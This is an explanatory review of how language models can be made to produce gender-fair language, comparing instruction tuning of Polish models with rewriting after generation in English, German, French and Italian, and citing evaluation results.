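# Gender-fair language in language models: instruction tuning compared with rewriting after generation

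## What is gender-fair language, and where can it enter a model's output?

Gender-fair language avoids using masculine forms for people in general. In English, that mostly means writing "police officer" instead of "policeman", or "they" instead of "he" when the person could be anyone. It takes more work in Polish, German and Italian, where most nouns for people have a masculine and a feminine form, and the masculine one by convention also covers mixed groups and people of unknown gender. Language models learn this convention from their training text. Developers can change the output by training the model further on gender-fair examples or by rewriting its text after generation.

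### Grammatical gender and the generic masculine

Languages differ in how much gender they mark, and Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser (2016), in *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?*, distinguish three types. In Finnish and Turkish neither nouns nor pronouns show gender. English and Swedish have mostly neutral nouns ("neighbor", "student") and put the gender in pronouns. In a grammatical-gender language such as German, French or Polish, every noun has a gender, whether it names a teacher or a plum, and the words that depend on it must agree. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, give this Polish example:

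> Tegoroczni laureaci Oscarów pozowali na czerwonym dywanie.

In the Polish sentence for "This year's Oscar winners posed on the red carpet", the adjective *tegoroczni* (this year's), the noun *laureaci* (winners) and the verb *pozowali* (posed) are all masculine. A writer who wants to mention the women among the winners can double all three, writing *tegoroczni laureaci i tegoroczne laureatki* and *pozowali i pozowały*, which lengthens the sentence from seven words to twelve. The English sentence needs no change, because none of its words shows gender. English has masculine defaults of its own, such as "chairman" or a "he" that refers back to "the typical student", but a writer can usually fix them one word at a time.

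Linguists use the term "generic masculine" for a masculine form that does not refer only to men. *GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024), which presents a test of gender-fair writing for Italian, distinguishes three cases. *I cittadini* (the citizens) can refer to a group of men and women. *Il candidato* (the candidate) can refer to a person not yet identified. *Il professore ordinario Maria Rossi* (the full professor Maria Rossi) uses a masculine title for a named woman.

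### How readers understand it

Psycholinguists have tested for decades whether the generic masculine is neutral by default, as its defenders hold. In a much-cited 2008 experiment, which *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings* summarises, Gygax and colleagues showed people a sentence such as "The social workers were walking through the station", then asked whether a second sentence mentioning either "the women" or "the men" in the group could sensibly follow. German and French readers, who had seen a masculine plural, accepted "the men" more often than "the women" and decided faster. They leaned toward men even for jobs that people associate with women. English readers followed stereotypes instead, taking beauticians for women and politicians for men, as Doyen and Todirascu (2025) recount in *Man Made Language Models?*.

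Many early studies were small, so Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, repeated a 2001 German experiment with 2,697 participants across twelve laboratories, up from 90 participants in the original. They asked participants to name three celebrities in each of several fields and varied only the wording of the request. Across the four original fields, which allow twelve names in total, participants named an average of 2.47 women after reading the generic masculine (*Politiker*), 3.6 after the paired form (*Politikerinnen und Politiker*) and 5.52 after the form with a capital I inside the word (*PolitikerInnen*). The capital I is all that distinguishes this last form from the ordinary feminine plural, so its higher average may come partly from people who read it as "women politicians".

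The same team also tried a neutral request, for "persons" in a field. It brought up about a fifth more women than the generic masculine did, while the paired form brought up about two fifths more.

Not every study finds the effect. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* describes two experiments on the Dutch word *zijn* (his) in sentences about people in general. In the first, eye movements suggested a male bias only among male readers, and only where the context carried no stereotype. The second found no bias. But Sczesny and colleagues list studies that found a male bias in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish, using methods as different as story writing and reaction times. The evidence for a male bias is strong for nouns that name roles and jobs, at least in German.

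### Paired, neutral and symbol forms

Writers have several ways around the generic masculine.

| Form | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | Polish "pacjenci i pacjentki" (patients) | Names the masculine and the feminine |
| Slash | Polish "student/studentka" (student) | Gives the same two forms, with a slash for the conjunction |
| Gender star | German "Lehrer*innen" (teachers) | Joins the masculine base and the feminine ending; its users mean it to cover people of every gender |
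| Neutral | Polish "personel medyczny" (medical staff) for "doctors and nurses" | Marks no one's gender |
| New ending | Italian "lə professorə" (the professor) | Puts a new vowel where the gendered ending would stand |

The choice depends partly on the kind of text. The Polish guidelines that Wróblewska and Żuk wrote for their models allow paired forms in speeches and press articles, and reserve neutral nouns for official documents, legal acts and forms to fill in. The choice also depends on the forms available in the language. Sczesny and colleagues point out that the Polish ending *-ka* makes feminine job titles but also names of things, so *marynarz* is a sailor but *marynarka* is a jacket.

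Researchers disagree about which of these forms to aim for, though the terms they use make this hard to see. Wróblewska and Żuk call language "inclusive" when it marks all genders explicitly, and they consider a fully neutral Polish largely unnatural. Work on Italian mostly favours neutral forms. Frenda and colleagues ask models for forms that hide gender, such as *il corpo docente* (the teaching body) for *i professori*, rather than forms that make it visible, such as *i professori e le professoresse*. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) study translation from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, and tell their models to avoid double feminine and masculine forms. A paired form that gets full marks in the Polish test would break the rules of this translation study, so scores from the two lines of work are not comparable. The term "gender-fair"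 covers both approaches.

Search and replace is not enough to make a text gender-fair, because the right form depends on who the people are, which a program may have to infer from context. Wróblewska (2025), in *PolEval 2025 Task 2*, an account of a competition for Polish models, uses the English sentence "Patients rated Eye Clinic positively." A good Polish translation names patients of both genders. If the clinic is instead Medifem, which treats only women, only the feminine form is correct.

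### Why models default to the masculine

A language model learns by predicting text, and standard text in these languages is full of generic masculines. Wróblewska and Żuk add that most training text is English, which marks little gender. A model therefore learns how to use gendered nouns and verbs mainly from these languages, which make up a small part of its training text.

Doyen and Todirascu measured the result in French by asking six models everyday questions that mentioned no particular person. A generic masculine appeared in 27.57 percent of the answers when the question contained none, and in 78.55 percent when it contained one. The answers therefore depend on the user's wording as well as the models' training. Every model used fewer than one inclusive form, such as *il ou elle* (he or she), for every hundred nouns for people.

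Human writers were not clearly better than the models at avoiding generic masculines. When the questions contained none, these forms made up 54 to 59 percent of the nouns for people in the models' answers, against 61 and 65 percent in two collections of French answers by humans. However, one of the human collections had a smaller share of answers with at least one generic masculine than any of the models. The models seem to imitate human usage more than exaggerate it. The six models were small or cheap ones from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, so the exact rates may not hold for today's systems.

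### How much of a text would change

Critics of gender-fair German often say that it makes texts long and hard to read. For *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language* (Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues, 2024), two annotators marked every word that a gender-fair version would change in 261 German press texts from 2006 to 2020. They worked by hand because *Wissenschaftler* (scientists) can mean men or people in general, and software could not yet tell which was meant.

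Gender-fair language would change 0.95 percent of all words in the 261 texts, with 0.73 percent in reports from the news agency dpa and 1.18 percent in three magazines. It would change a quarter of the nouns for people, and 98 of the texts would not change at all.

This figure counts the words that need a change and leaves out the extra words that a paired form adds. It is also specific to German, where verbs show no gender and plural articles and adjectives look the same for both genders, so nine in ten of the affected words were nouns. The share is probably higher in Polish. Three of the seven words in the Polish sentence about the Oscar winners are affected, though one sentence is too little to estimate the share from.

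### Where developers can step in

Gender-fair language can first enter through the training data. Doyen and Todirascu suggest rewriting the generic masculines in a text collection before training a model on it, as one way to reduce the bias. This only helps developers who are about to train a model.

The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on pairs of requests and desired answers. Wróblewska and Żuk do this with IPIS, a set of human-written Polish examples. The new behaviour is then part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so users don't need to ask for it.

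The prompt is a third place where gender-fair language can enter. A user or an organisation can put guidelines or a few solved examples before the request, without changing the model's weights. Savoldi and colleagues, for example, give their models written rules for neutral translation and four sample translations.

Finally, a separate step can rewrite the text after the model has generated it. *GeNRe* (2025), a paper on a French rewriting system, defines the task as producing one or more alternative sentences that neutralise gender, use inclusive forms or switch to a different gender. The rewriter can be a model trained for this purpose or a general chatbot, and it works on text from any source, including human writers. Rewriting overlaps with instruction tuning, since it is one of the two tasks in the Polish training set.

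### How researchers score the result

Most of the tests report some of the following four measures. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a system's edits that were right) and recall (the share of the needed edits that it made):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a text needs ten edits and a system makes eight, six of them correctly. Precision is six out of eight, or 75 percent, recall is six out of ten, or 60 percent, and F1, which combines the two, is about 67 percent. BLEU scores how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference text that a human prepared. chrF makes the same comparison with sequences of characters, so a wrong ending lowers the score less than a wrong word does. BERTScore uses a language model to compare two texts by meaning instead of spelling.

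F1 is the most informative of these metrics for gender-fair rewriting because few words need to change. Based on the count by Müller-Spitzer and colleagues, a program that returned a German press text unchanged would get about 99 words in 100 right. Its BLEU and chrF would be high, but its recall would be zero. BLEU and chrF are still useful for checking that a system has not paraphrased or damaged the rest of the text. Wróblewska and Żuk use them for that and leave out BERTScore because they want to see exactly which words changed.

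In gender-fair Polish, "posłowie i posłanki", "posłanki/posłowie" and "posł*owie/anki" are all acceptable ways to write "deputies". Before computing F1, Wróblewska expands each variant into the full masculine and feminine nouns and drops the conjunctions and punctuation, so using a slash instead of an asterisk doesn't lower a model's score.

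## How is gender-fair language trained into a model?

In August 2025, Wróblewska and Żuk published what they believe is the first attempt to make language models gender-fair through instruction tuning. They compiled human-written examples in Polish, trained seven existing models on them, and released the examples and the best of the trained models.

### The case for building it in

Wróblewska and Żuk want the model to write gender-fair Polish by default, and they contrast their method with approaches that correct a model's output in a "postprocessing step". Wróblewska set the same aim for entrants in the 2025 competition, urging them to treat inclusivity as a built-in property of a model instead of an "optional add-on".

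Their main reason is that models may affect the language itself. Polish is already changing. Wróblewska notes that a female minister is now often called *ministra*, whereas a few years ago the masculine *minister* was usual. People increasingly write, translate and correct text with language models, and models that keep defaulting to the masculine could slow or even stop this change. A trained model could help everyone who uses it, without anyone having to add a rewriting step.

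Wróblewska and Żuk also wanted to improve existing open models so that other researchers could repeat their experiments, rather than build a new rewriter or depend on a proprietary model such as GPT-4.

The plan works only if the training carries over to other kinds of writing. Wróblewska and Żuk cite Wei and colleagues, who found in 2022 that training a model on more kinds of instructions improved its performance on tasks it had never seen. However, the Polish examples cover only proofreading and translation, and in both the model transforms a finished text. None of the examples shows a gender-fair answer to an ordinary question. A model could learn from them to make a text gender-fair on request and still use generic masculines in its own answers.

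The paper's tests measure only how well trained and untrained models proofread and translate. They do not compare a trained model's own writing with text that a separate system has rewritten, so the preference for training over rewriting is still based on argument rather than test results.

### The training examples

The Inclusive Polish Instruction Set (IPIS) grew out of PLLuM, a project in which Polish research institutes build language models for Polish. The dataset's page, *IPIS* (Wróblewska, 2025), lists source texts including the Polish constitution, the EU treaties, parliamentary debates, a balanced corpus of written Polish, and the internal rules of the institute where Wróblewska and Żuk work. The genres include news and narrative texts.

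Two annotators rewrote the passages that contained generic masculines and left neutral passages unchanged. A senior annotator then checked the results. If both versions of a passage were good, both went into the set, so that the training data would include more than one solution. The set therefore probably contains more items than distinct passages.

| Task | Training items | Development items | Test items |
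|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 23,532 | 2,732 | 5,278 |
| Translation | 1,728 | 304 | 456 |

The model learns from the training items. Developers use the development items to follow its progress and keep the test items for the final evaluation.

A proofreading item consists of a request, a source text and a target, which is the answer that the model should give. One item is about a jury of pianists, and its request reads:

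> Przeredaguj tekst w standardowym języku polskim, aby nie zawierał treści krzywdzących i wykluczających.

This asks the model to edit a text in standard Polish so that nothing in it hurts or excludes anyone. These are the main phrases of the source text and what becomes of them in the target:

| Meaning | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Poles, pianists and educators | 8 Polaków, pianistów i pedagogów | 8 Pol\*aków/ek, pianist\*ów/ek i pedago\*gów/żek |
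| their own students | własnych uczniów | własnych ucz\*niów/ennic |
| they will not have (a vote) | nie będą mieli | nie będą mi\*eli/ały |
| the prize winner (Emanuel Ax) | laureat | laureat |
| the Russian pianist (Bella Davidovich) | rosyjska pianistka | rosyjska pianistka |

The target uses the gender star. "Pol\*aków/ek" is short for *Polaków* and *Polek*, the masculine and feminine genitive forms of "Poles". The verb also changes to agree with both genders. But *laureat* stays masculine because Emanuel Ax is a man. Items like this one teach the model which masculine forms to change and which to keep.

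The proofreading request mentions "exclusionary content" but not gender. Without the training, a model would have to infer that this phrase means generic masculines. The training provides thousands of examples of what the annotators meant. Wróblewska and Żuk wrote 260 versions of the request and assigned them to the items at random, which should keep the model from responding to only one wording. Some versions ask directly for an "inclusive version" of the text.

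The translation items go in both directions between English and gender-fair Polish. Polish wordings that name both genders, such as *pracowników i pracownic*, become "workers" in English. Translating into Polish is harder because the model has to add the second gender in the right places.

With so few translation items, models also have little chance to learn how to spell the star forms. Czajka (2025), in *Lightweight IPIS Instruction Tuning of Bielik-7B for Gender-Inclusive Polish↔English Translation*, trained a small Polish model on these items and listed its typical mistakes. The model sometimes left out the feminine half of a pair. It also misplaced the star, which should come after the letters that both forms share, and wrote "pracowni\*cy/ce" for "workers" instead of "pracownic\*y/e". Sometimes it used a star form where a neutral wording would have been enough.

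### The rules in the system prompt

Wróblewska and Żuk also wrote a system prompt, in a Polish and an English version, that sets out the rules for gender-fair Polish. The proofreading version gives the model the role of an editor and a procedure with four steps:

1. Identify the genre of the text and the forms that the genre allows.
2. Find the exclusionary expressions.
3. Replace them with forms that suit the genre.
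4. Adjust the words that depend on them, so that the grammar stays correct.

The exclusionary expressions use the generic masculine for a mixed group, an unspecified person or a woman, the same three uses that Frenda and colleagues describe in Italian. For example, *Dyrektor Kwiatkowska* should become *dyrektorka Kwiatkowska* (Director Kwiatkowska).

The genre decides which replacements the model may use:

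| Form | Speeches | Narrative, scientific and press texts | Forms, official documents and legal acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, with "and" | Yes | Yes | Only when addressing the reader |
| Slash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gender star | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Osoba* (person) with a description | No | No | Yes |
| Neutral collective noun | No | No | Yes |

The *osoba* form turns *uczestnicy spotkania* (participants in the meeting) into *osoby uczestniczące w spotkaniu* (persons participating in the meeting). *Osoba* is grammatically feminine but can refer to a person of any gender. The star is probably missing from speeches because it can't be pronounced.

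The prompt also covers agreement. Verbs and adjectives must match both the masculine and feminine forms of a noun, as the adjective does in "pracowni\*cy/czki naukow\*i/e" (research workers). Pronouns must match throughout the text, so a sentence about a "student\*ka" continues with *jego/jej* (his/her). The model must also use Polish's special numerals for mixed groups, such as *pięcioro* instead of the ordinary *pięć* for five candidates of both genders.

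Finally, the prompt forbids the model to paraphrase anything else or to add text that the rules do not require.

According to the paper, Wróblewska and Żuk trained each model in three versions, with the Polish system prompt, with the English one, and with none. The versions without a system prompt learned the rules only from the examples, and they did better on proofreading than the other two. In the later account of the competition, Wróblewska mentions the system prompt only as something given to the models after training. If the prompt was used only then, the lower scores of the versions with a prompt may partly come from giving models a long prompt that was not part of their training.

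### The seven models

All seven models could already follow instructions before this training. Three are multilingual and four are specifically Polish. They are small by today's standards.

| Model | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 8 billion | Multilingual model |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | Multilingual model |
| Mistral-Nemo | 12 billion | Multilingual model |
| Bielik-7B | 7 billion | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
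| Bielik-11B | 11 billion | Mistral-7B-v0.2 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B |
| PLLuM-12B | 12 billion | Mistral-Nemo |

The paper's appendix appears to mix up two of these models. It describes Llama-PLLuM-8B as an 11-billion-parameter model based on Mixtral 8x22B, and Bielik-11B as a model built on Llama 3.1 8B. PLLuM's model card lists Llama-PLLuM-8B with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B as its base.

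Bielik-11B's model card, SpeakLeash's *Bielik 11B v2.3 Instruct*, describes it as a merge of three earlier Bielik models. SpeakLeash's *Bielik 11B v2.3 Instruct bnb 4bit*, the card of a compressed copy, traces the underlying model to Mistral-7B-v0.2. Mixtral 8x22B's only role was as the source of some of Bielik's training examples.

Two of the Polish models are built directly on multilingual models in the same experiment or on their base versions. Llama-PLLuM-8B is built on Llama, and PLLuM-12B on Mistral-Nemo, so the experiment can also give some idea of whether extra training on Polish text helps a model learn gender-fair Polish.

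### Why humans wrote all the examples

Developers often use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one, because human examples are slow and expensive to produce. Wróblewska and Żuk chose not to, so that their models would not reinforce biases or copy the undesirable behavior of larger models.

Larger models, like smaller ones, have learned mostly from standard Polish, so a larger model will probably leave some generic masculines in the training examples it writes. A smaller model trained on those examples will learn to leave them in too.

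But the precaution covers only the last stage of training. SpeakLeash had trained Bielik-11B on more than 20 million instructions, some of which it generated with Mixtral 8x22B because it lacked good Polish ones. The PLLuM team used about 10,000 synthetic instructions, along with about 40,000 written by people and 50,000 converted from existing Polish text collections. The models may therefore have learned a tendency to use masculine forms from larger models' output before they were trained on any gender-fair examples.

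Relying on human writers also keeps the dataset small. Wróblewska and Żuk suspect that 1,728 translation items were too few and that training on them made some models worse at translating into Polish.

### How LoRA changes a model

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory. Wróblewska and Żuk instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that uses less memory and that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021.

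A language model keeps most of its weights in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is. It trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, and adds their product to W:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. A higher value of r, called the rank, allows more complicated changes to W but means more numbers to train. The number α (alpha) scales the change.

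Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with about 8 billion parameters:

- The full matrix W holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers.
- At rank 128, B holds 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 numbers, and A holds just as many.
- Together A and B hold 1,048,576 numbers.

LoRA therefore trains about 1.05 million numbers for this matrix instead of 16.8 million, or one sixteenth.

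Wróblewska and Żuk used a rank r of 128 and an α of 256, so the change BA was multiplied by α/r = 2. They went through the training items three times. Czajka used a rank of 64 and an α of 16 for the translation model, so α/r was 0.25.

After training, developers can add the change to W permanently, and the model runs as fast as before. They can also store A and B in a separate file and load them only when they want gender-fair output. Even "built-in" behaviour can therefore be optional for whoever runs the model, though not for users without access to the weights.

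### Which words count in training

During training, the model reads an item and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The loss measures how wrong each prediction is and equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 90 percent gives a loss of 0.11, and 1 percent gives 4.6. The training software changes A and B step by step to lower the average loss.

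Suppose the target contains "Pol\*aków/ek". A model whose earlier training text nearly always had *Polaków* will at first give the star a very low probability. This makes the loss high, so training raises that probability. After enough examples, the model is likely to produce the star there.

Developers have to decide which tokens to include in the average. Wróblewska and Żuk kept their software's default setting, which counts every token in the item, including the request and the source text. In proofreading, the source text is standard Polish, so this setting also trains the model to predict the generic masculines it is supposed to replace. SpeakLeash instead counted only the target's tokens when it trained Bielik-11B to follow instructions.

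*Less is More* (Majczyk, 2025) compared the two settings. Majczyk won the proofreading part of the Polish competition with Qwen3-8B, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, counting only the target tokens. Majczyk chose this setting because every item included a long system prompt, and feared that the model would memorise these instructions instead of learning the task. The prompt has 3,167 characters, while the average source text has 466 and the average target 482, so the target makes up only about 11 percent of an item.

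The model reached an average F1 of 60.8 percent when trained with the loss on all tokens and 61.3 percent with the loss on the target only. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), so a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in five even if the two settings were equally good. One likely explanation is that the system prompt is the same in every item, so the model soon learns to predict it almost perfectly and it then adds very little to the loss.

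The comparison is too small to rule out a real difference. Majczyk trained one model for each setting and ran it three times on the test texts. Because the model generates text partly at random, these runs show how much its output varies, but not how much the result would change if the model were trained again.

For models trained without a system prompt, such as Wróblewska and Żuk's best ones, the target makes up about 46 percent of an average item, so the length of the instructions matters much less.

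### How high the rank should be

Majczyk also trained Qwen3-8B at five ranks, each time counting only the target tokens. The middle column shows how many numbers LoRA would train for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from the example above.

| Rank | Trained numbers per matrix | Average F1 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65,536 | 58.0 |
| 16 | 131,072 | 57.3 |
| 32 | 262,144 | 62.8 |
| 64 | 524,288 | 61.3 |
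| 128 | 1,048,576 | 60.7 |

Scores rise by more than five points between rank 16 and rank 32, where they peak, and then fall slightly, perhaps because a model with more trainable parameters starts to memorise its training examples. Gender-fair proofreading therefore seems to need only a modest change to the model's weights.

The order of the three highest ranks is less certain, since Majczyk again trained only one model for each. The paper does not report α. If α stayed the same throughout, a higher rank also made the factor α/r smaller, so the table does not separate the effect of rank from that of α/r. Majczyk also compared the ranks on the test texts, so the 62.8 percent for the best-scoring rank is probably a little too high.

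Wróblewska and Żuk used rank 128 for all their models, four times the rank that worked best for Majczyk. A lower rank might have worked just as well for them, but the two set-ups also differ in other ways. Majczyk trained a different model, went through the items twice instead of three times, and used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times as high.

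## How does rewriting after generation work, and how good is it?

A rewriter is a separate model that takes a finished text, written by a person or a language model, and returns a gender-fair version. It doesn't need access to the weights of the model that generated the text, so developers can add one to almost any system.

The main obstacle is a shortage of training data. A rewriter learns from pairs of sentences, one with masculine defaults and one without, but hardly anyone publishes the same text in both versions. Developers have mostly had to create the pairs, and their methods differ by language.

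### Hand-written rules for English

In *NeuTral Rewriter*, Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021) started with rules that replace "he" and "she" with "they". Most replacements are simple, but "her" becomes "them" in "I gave it to her" and "their" in "It is her book", so the program first analyses the grammar of the sentence. A grammar checker then corrects the verbs, changing "they works" to "they work".

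They ran this program on 2.26 million sentences from Reddit and trained a neural model on the resulting pairs. The model does not need the grammar analysis.

To score the results they used the word error rate, which counts the words that someone would have to replace, insert or delete to turn the output into a human reference, and divides by the length of the reference:

word error rate = (replaced + inserted + deleted words) / words in the reference

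If the reference is "They know their job" and the output is still "She knows her job", three of the four words are wrong, so the word error rate is 75 percent. A lower rate is better, and the rate for unchanged text shows how much there was to fix.

| Test sentences | Unchanged | Rules | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,167 constructed sentences | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| 500 from film subtitles | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
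| 500 from Reddit | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% |

The neural model made 14 errors in these sentences, while the rules that had produced its training data made 88. For example, the rules turned "He's worked" into "They are worked". Such errors were probably too rare and irregular in the training pairs for the model to learn them.

English is an easy case because little besides pronouns and a few job titles has to change. The rewriter works one sentence at a time and can't make one person's pronouns neutral while leaving another's unchanged. Vanmassenhove and colleagues warned that few other languages had settled on neutral pronouns and endings, which makes the method hard to transfer.

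### Training pairs made in reverse for German

Using rules to turn standard German into gender-fair German requires identifying which nouns refer to people. *Leiter* can mean a leader or a ladder, and only the leader should get a gender star. Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, avoided this problem by working in the opposite direction. They collected sentences from the web that already contained gender-fair forms and converted those forms to masculine ones. This requires no disambiguation because a form like *Leiter\*in* can only refer to a person.

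They didn't write rules for this step either. Translation programs tend to default to the masculine, so they translated each sentence into English and back. One of their examples shows how it works:

1. The original sentence begins "Denn jede Begegnung mit einem\*r Schüler\*in ist anders" (every encounter with a student is different) and goes on to say that the families differ too.
2. The English translation has "a student", which shows no gender.
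3. The translation back into German has *einem Schüler*, the masculine. It also changes the word order and makes the first half of the sentence the reason for the second.
4. A short program puts only the masculine words into the original sentence, which now begins "Denn jede Begegnung mit einem Schüler ist anders" and otherwise stays as it was.

The sentence from step 4 becomes the input and the sentence from step 1 becomes the target. The two differ only in gender. A person wrote the German target, so any mistakes the procedure makes end up in the input, where the model doesn't learn to imitate them.

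In a sample of 100 sentences, the round trip turned about 90 percent of the gender-fair forms into generic masculines. The team obtained 8.8 million pairs this way. They also generated extra inputs with feminine forms and extra examples with singular nouns, which were scarce. Sentences that needed no change made up 30 percent of the training data, so that the model would learn to leave such text alone.

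The rewriter was tested on 1,200 sentences from German newspapers and compared with a rule-based system that Diesner-Mayer and Seidel published in 2022. The table gives word error rates.

| Sentences | Unchanged | Rule-based system | Neural rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.56% | 15.01% | 13.18% |
| Masculine forms | 19.07% | 7.81% | 13.33% |
| Feminine forms | 22.05% | 22.22% | 13.03% |
| Plural | 15.98% | 10.39% | 4.67% |
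| Singular | 24.06% | 18.55% | 19.69% |

The neural rewriter did better overall because half of the test consists of feminine forms, which the rules don't cover. The rules did clearly better on masculine forms, which are the usual reason for wanting a rewriter. The neural rewriter was weakest on singular forms, where German articles, adjectives and pronouns have to change along with the noun. It removed most of the errors in the plural, where those words stay the same.

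Amrhein and colleagues then asked 294 volunteers, recruited through groups that oppose gender discrimination, to rate six paragraphs for gender-fairness on a scale from 1 to 5. The original paragraphs averaged 1.79, the rewriter's versions 2.93 and a human's versions 3.98, so the rewriter achieved about half the improvement that the human did. It came close to the human on a leaflet for a contraceptive pill (3.71 against 4.01) but did badly on the rules of a card game (1.86 against 4.03), which are full of singular phrases such as *der nächste Spieler* (the next player).

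About 68 percent of the volunteers disagreed that an error-free text with generic masculines is better than a gender-fair text with errors. The volunteers already cared about gender-fair language and rated the paragraphs only for fairness. Other readers may be less forgiving of the mistakes.

### Collective nouns for French

The French rewriter *GeNRe* replaces masculine plurals with collective nouns, such as *le lectorat* (the readership) for *les lecteurs* (the readers). A collective noun's grammatical gender doesn't depend on who belongs to the group. However, the noun is singular, so its article, adjectives and verb have to be singular too. *Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal* (avid readers fund the newspaper) becomes *Le lectorat assidu finance le journal*.

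Doyen and Todirascu compiled a dictionary of 315 collective nouns and wrote a program that swaps them in and adjusts the words that depend on them. They trained two small language models, T5 and M2M100, on the program's output, and prompted a general model, Claude 3 Opus, in three ways. The test used 500 sentences that they had rewritten by hand, half from Wikipedia and half from the European Parliament.

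| Method | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 12.53% |
| Rules with dictionary | 3.92% |
| M2M100, trained | 5.41% |
| T5, trained | 5.49% |
| Claude, told which collective noun to use | 4.45% |
| Claude, asked to correct the rules' output | 10.14% |
| Claude, asked to find a collective noun itself | 12.29% |

(The paper prints 3.81 percent as the average for the rules, but its scores for the two halves of the test, 4.03 and 3.81, average 3.92.)

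In French, unlike English, the trained models did worse than the rules that had produced their training data. Claude handled the grammar well once it had the right noun. Without the dictionary, though, its output was about as far from the reference as the original text was, partly because the metric counts a different but acceptable noun as an error. Claude also chose nouns that didn't fit or didn't exist. When it corrected the rules' output, it sometimes put the masculine back, for example changing *la rébellion cachée* (the hidden rebellion) to *les rebelles cachés* (the hidden rebels).

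A dictionary makes the rewriter predictable, but the method only works for groups of people that French has a suitable collective noun for, so it can't rewrite a reference to a single doctor or candidate.

### Expert examples for official Italian

Greco, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Inclusive Language Writing in Italian Formal Communications*, relied on people for their training pairs. Thirteen language experts collected 227 documents from Italian universities and public offices, and produced 4,705 pairs of sentences. They ruled out slashes, asterisks and the schwa (ə) because these can trip up the screen readers that blind people use. Their rewrites use five strategies:

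| Strategy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Word with one form for all genders | *i professori* (the professors) | *docenti* (teachers) |
| Collective noun | *il professore* (the professor) | *il personale insegnante* (the teaching staff) |
| Field instead of people | *gli scienziati* (the scientists) | *la scienza* (science) |
| General word for people | *gli accompagnatori* (the chaperones) | *le persone che accompagnano* (the people accompanying) |
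| Omission | *Il professore può preparare la lezione* (the professor can prepare the lesson) | *È possibile preparare la lezione* (it is possible to prepare the lesson) |

The tool Inclusively has two parts, a classifier and a rewriter. The classifier labels each sentence as neutral, inclusive or non-inclusive, and only non-inclusive sentences go to the rewriter. In a typical result from the model card of the released *Inclusively Rewriting model*, *I professori devono essere preparati* (the professors must be prepared) becomes *Il personale docente deve essere preparato* (the teaching staff must be prepared).

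Six experts judged the rewriter's output for 100 sentences and found 73 fully correct. The rewriter fixed the gendered forms but changed the meaning in 13 sentences, fixed only some of the forms in 8, and fixed none in 6. The model card reports a slightly lower share of correct rewrites, 69.5 percent.

The classifier finds 92 percent of the sentences that need a change. If the rewriter succeeds on 73 percent of those, the tool as a whole fully fixes about two thirds of the problem sentences. That is useful for a writer who checks each suggestion, as Greco and colleagues intend, but it would be risky as an automatic last step without review.

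With 75 template-based examples added to the training set, the share of correct rewrites rose from 68 to 73 percent and BLEU from 80.3 to 80.8. With 100 test sentences, the five-point gain could be due to chance, but even a real gain of that size would barely change BLEU.

### General models prompted to rewrite Italian

General chat models can rewrite text without any special training. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, tested eleven of them, along with Inclusively, on 750 sentences from the translation benchmark mGeNTE. All the sentences mark gender unnecessarily. The paper's opening example shows how much may have to change:

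- *Tutti i senatori sono stati informati* (all the senators have been informed) marks the masculine in almost every word.
- *Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione* is neutral, with a new subject and a new verb. It means that every member of the Senate has received the information.

The chat models received one of two instructions, each in Italian or English. The short one, from the challenge by Frenda and colleagues, was to use gender-neutral language for people. The long one listed strategies and prohibited asterisks, schwas and paired forms. Every prompt also contained the same eight solved examples.

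The team used GPT-4o, another language model, to classify each output sentence as neutral or not. The neutrality score is the percentage classified as neutral. They used BERTScore to measure how much of the meaning the outputs preserved. To interpret that score, they compared professional neutral rewrites with their originals. The rewrites averaged 93.3 on a scale where identical texts score 100, with a standard deviation of 5.5. The team took one standard deviation below the average, 87.9, as the lower limit of human performance.

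| Model | Parameters | Neutral, average of four prompts | Neutral, best prompt | Average BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | 78.4% | 89.1% | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 53.4% | 57.2% | 89.2 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 48.8% | 54.7% | 92.8 |
| Phi 4 | 14 billion | 48.0% | 50.3% | 91.2 |
| Inclusively | 0.78 billion | 38.8% (no prompt) | – | 96.4 |
| LLaMAntino | 8 billion | 38.1% | 46.5% | 89.1 |
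| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 33.4% | 34.7% | 96.7 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 32.4% | 33.5% | 96.1 |
| Velvet | 14 billion | 31.0% | 34.3% | 89.9 |
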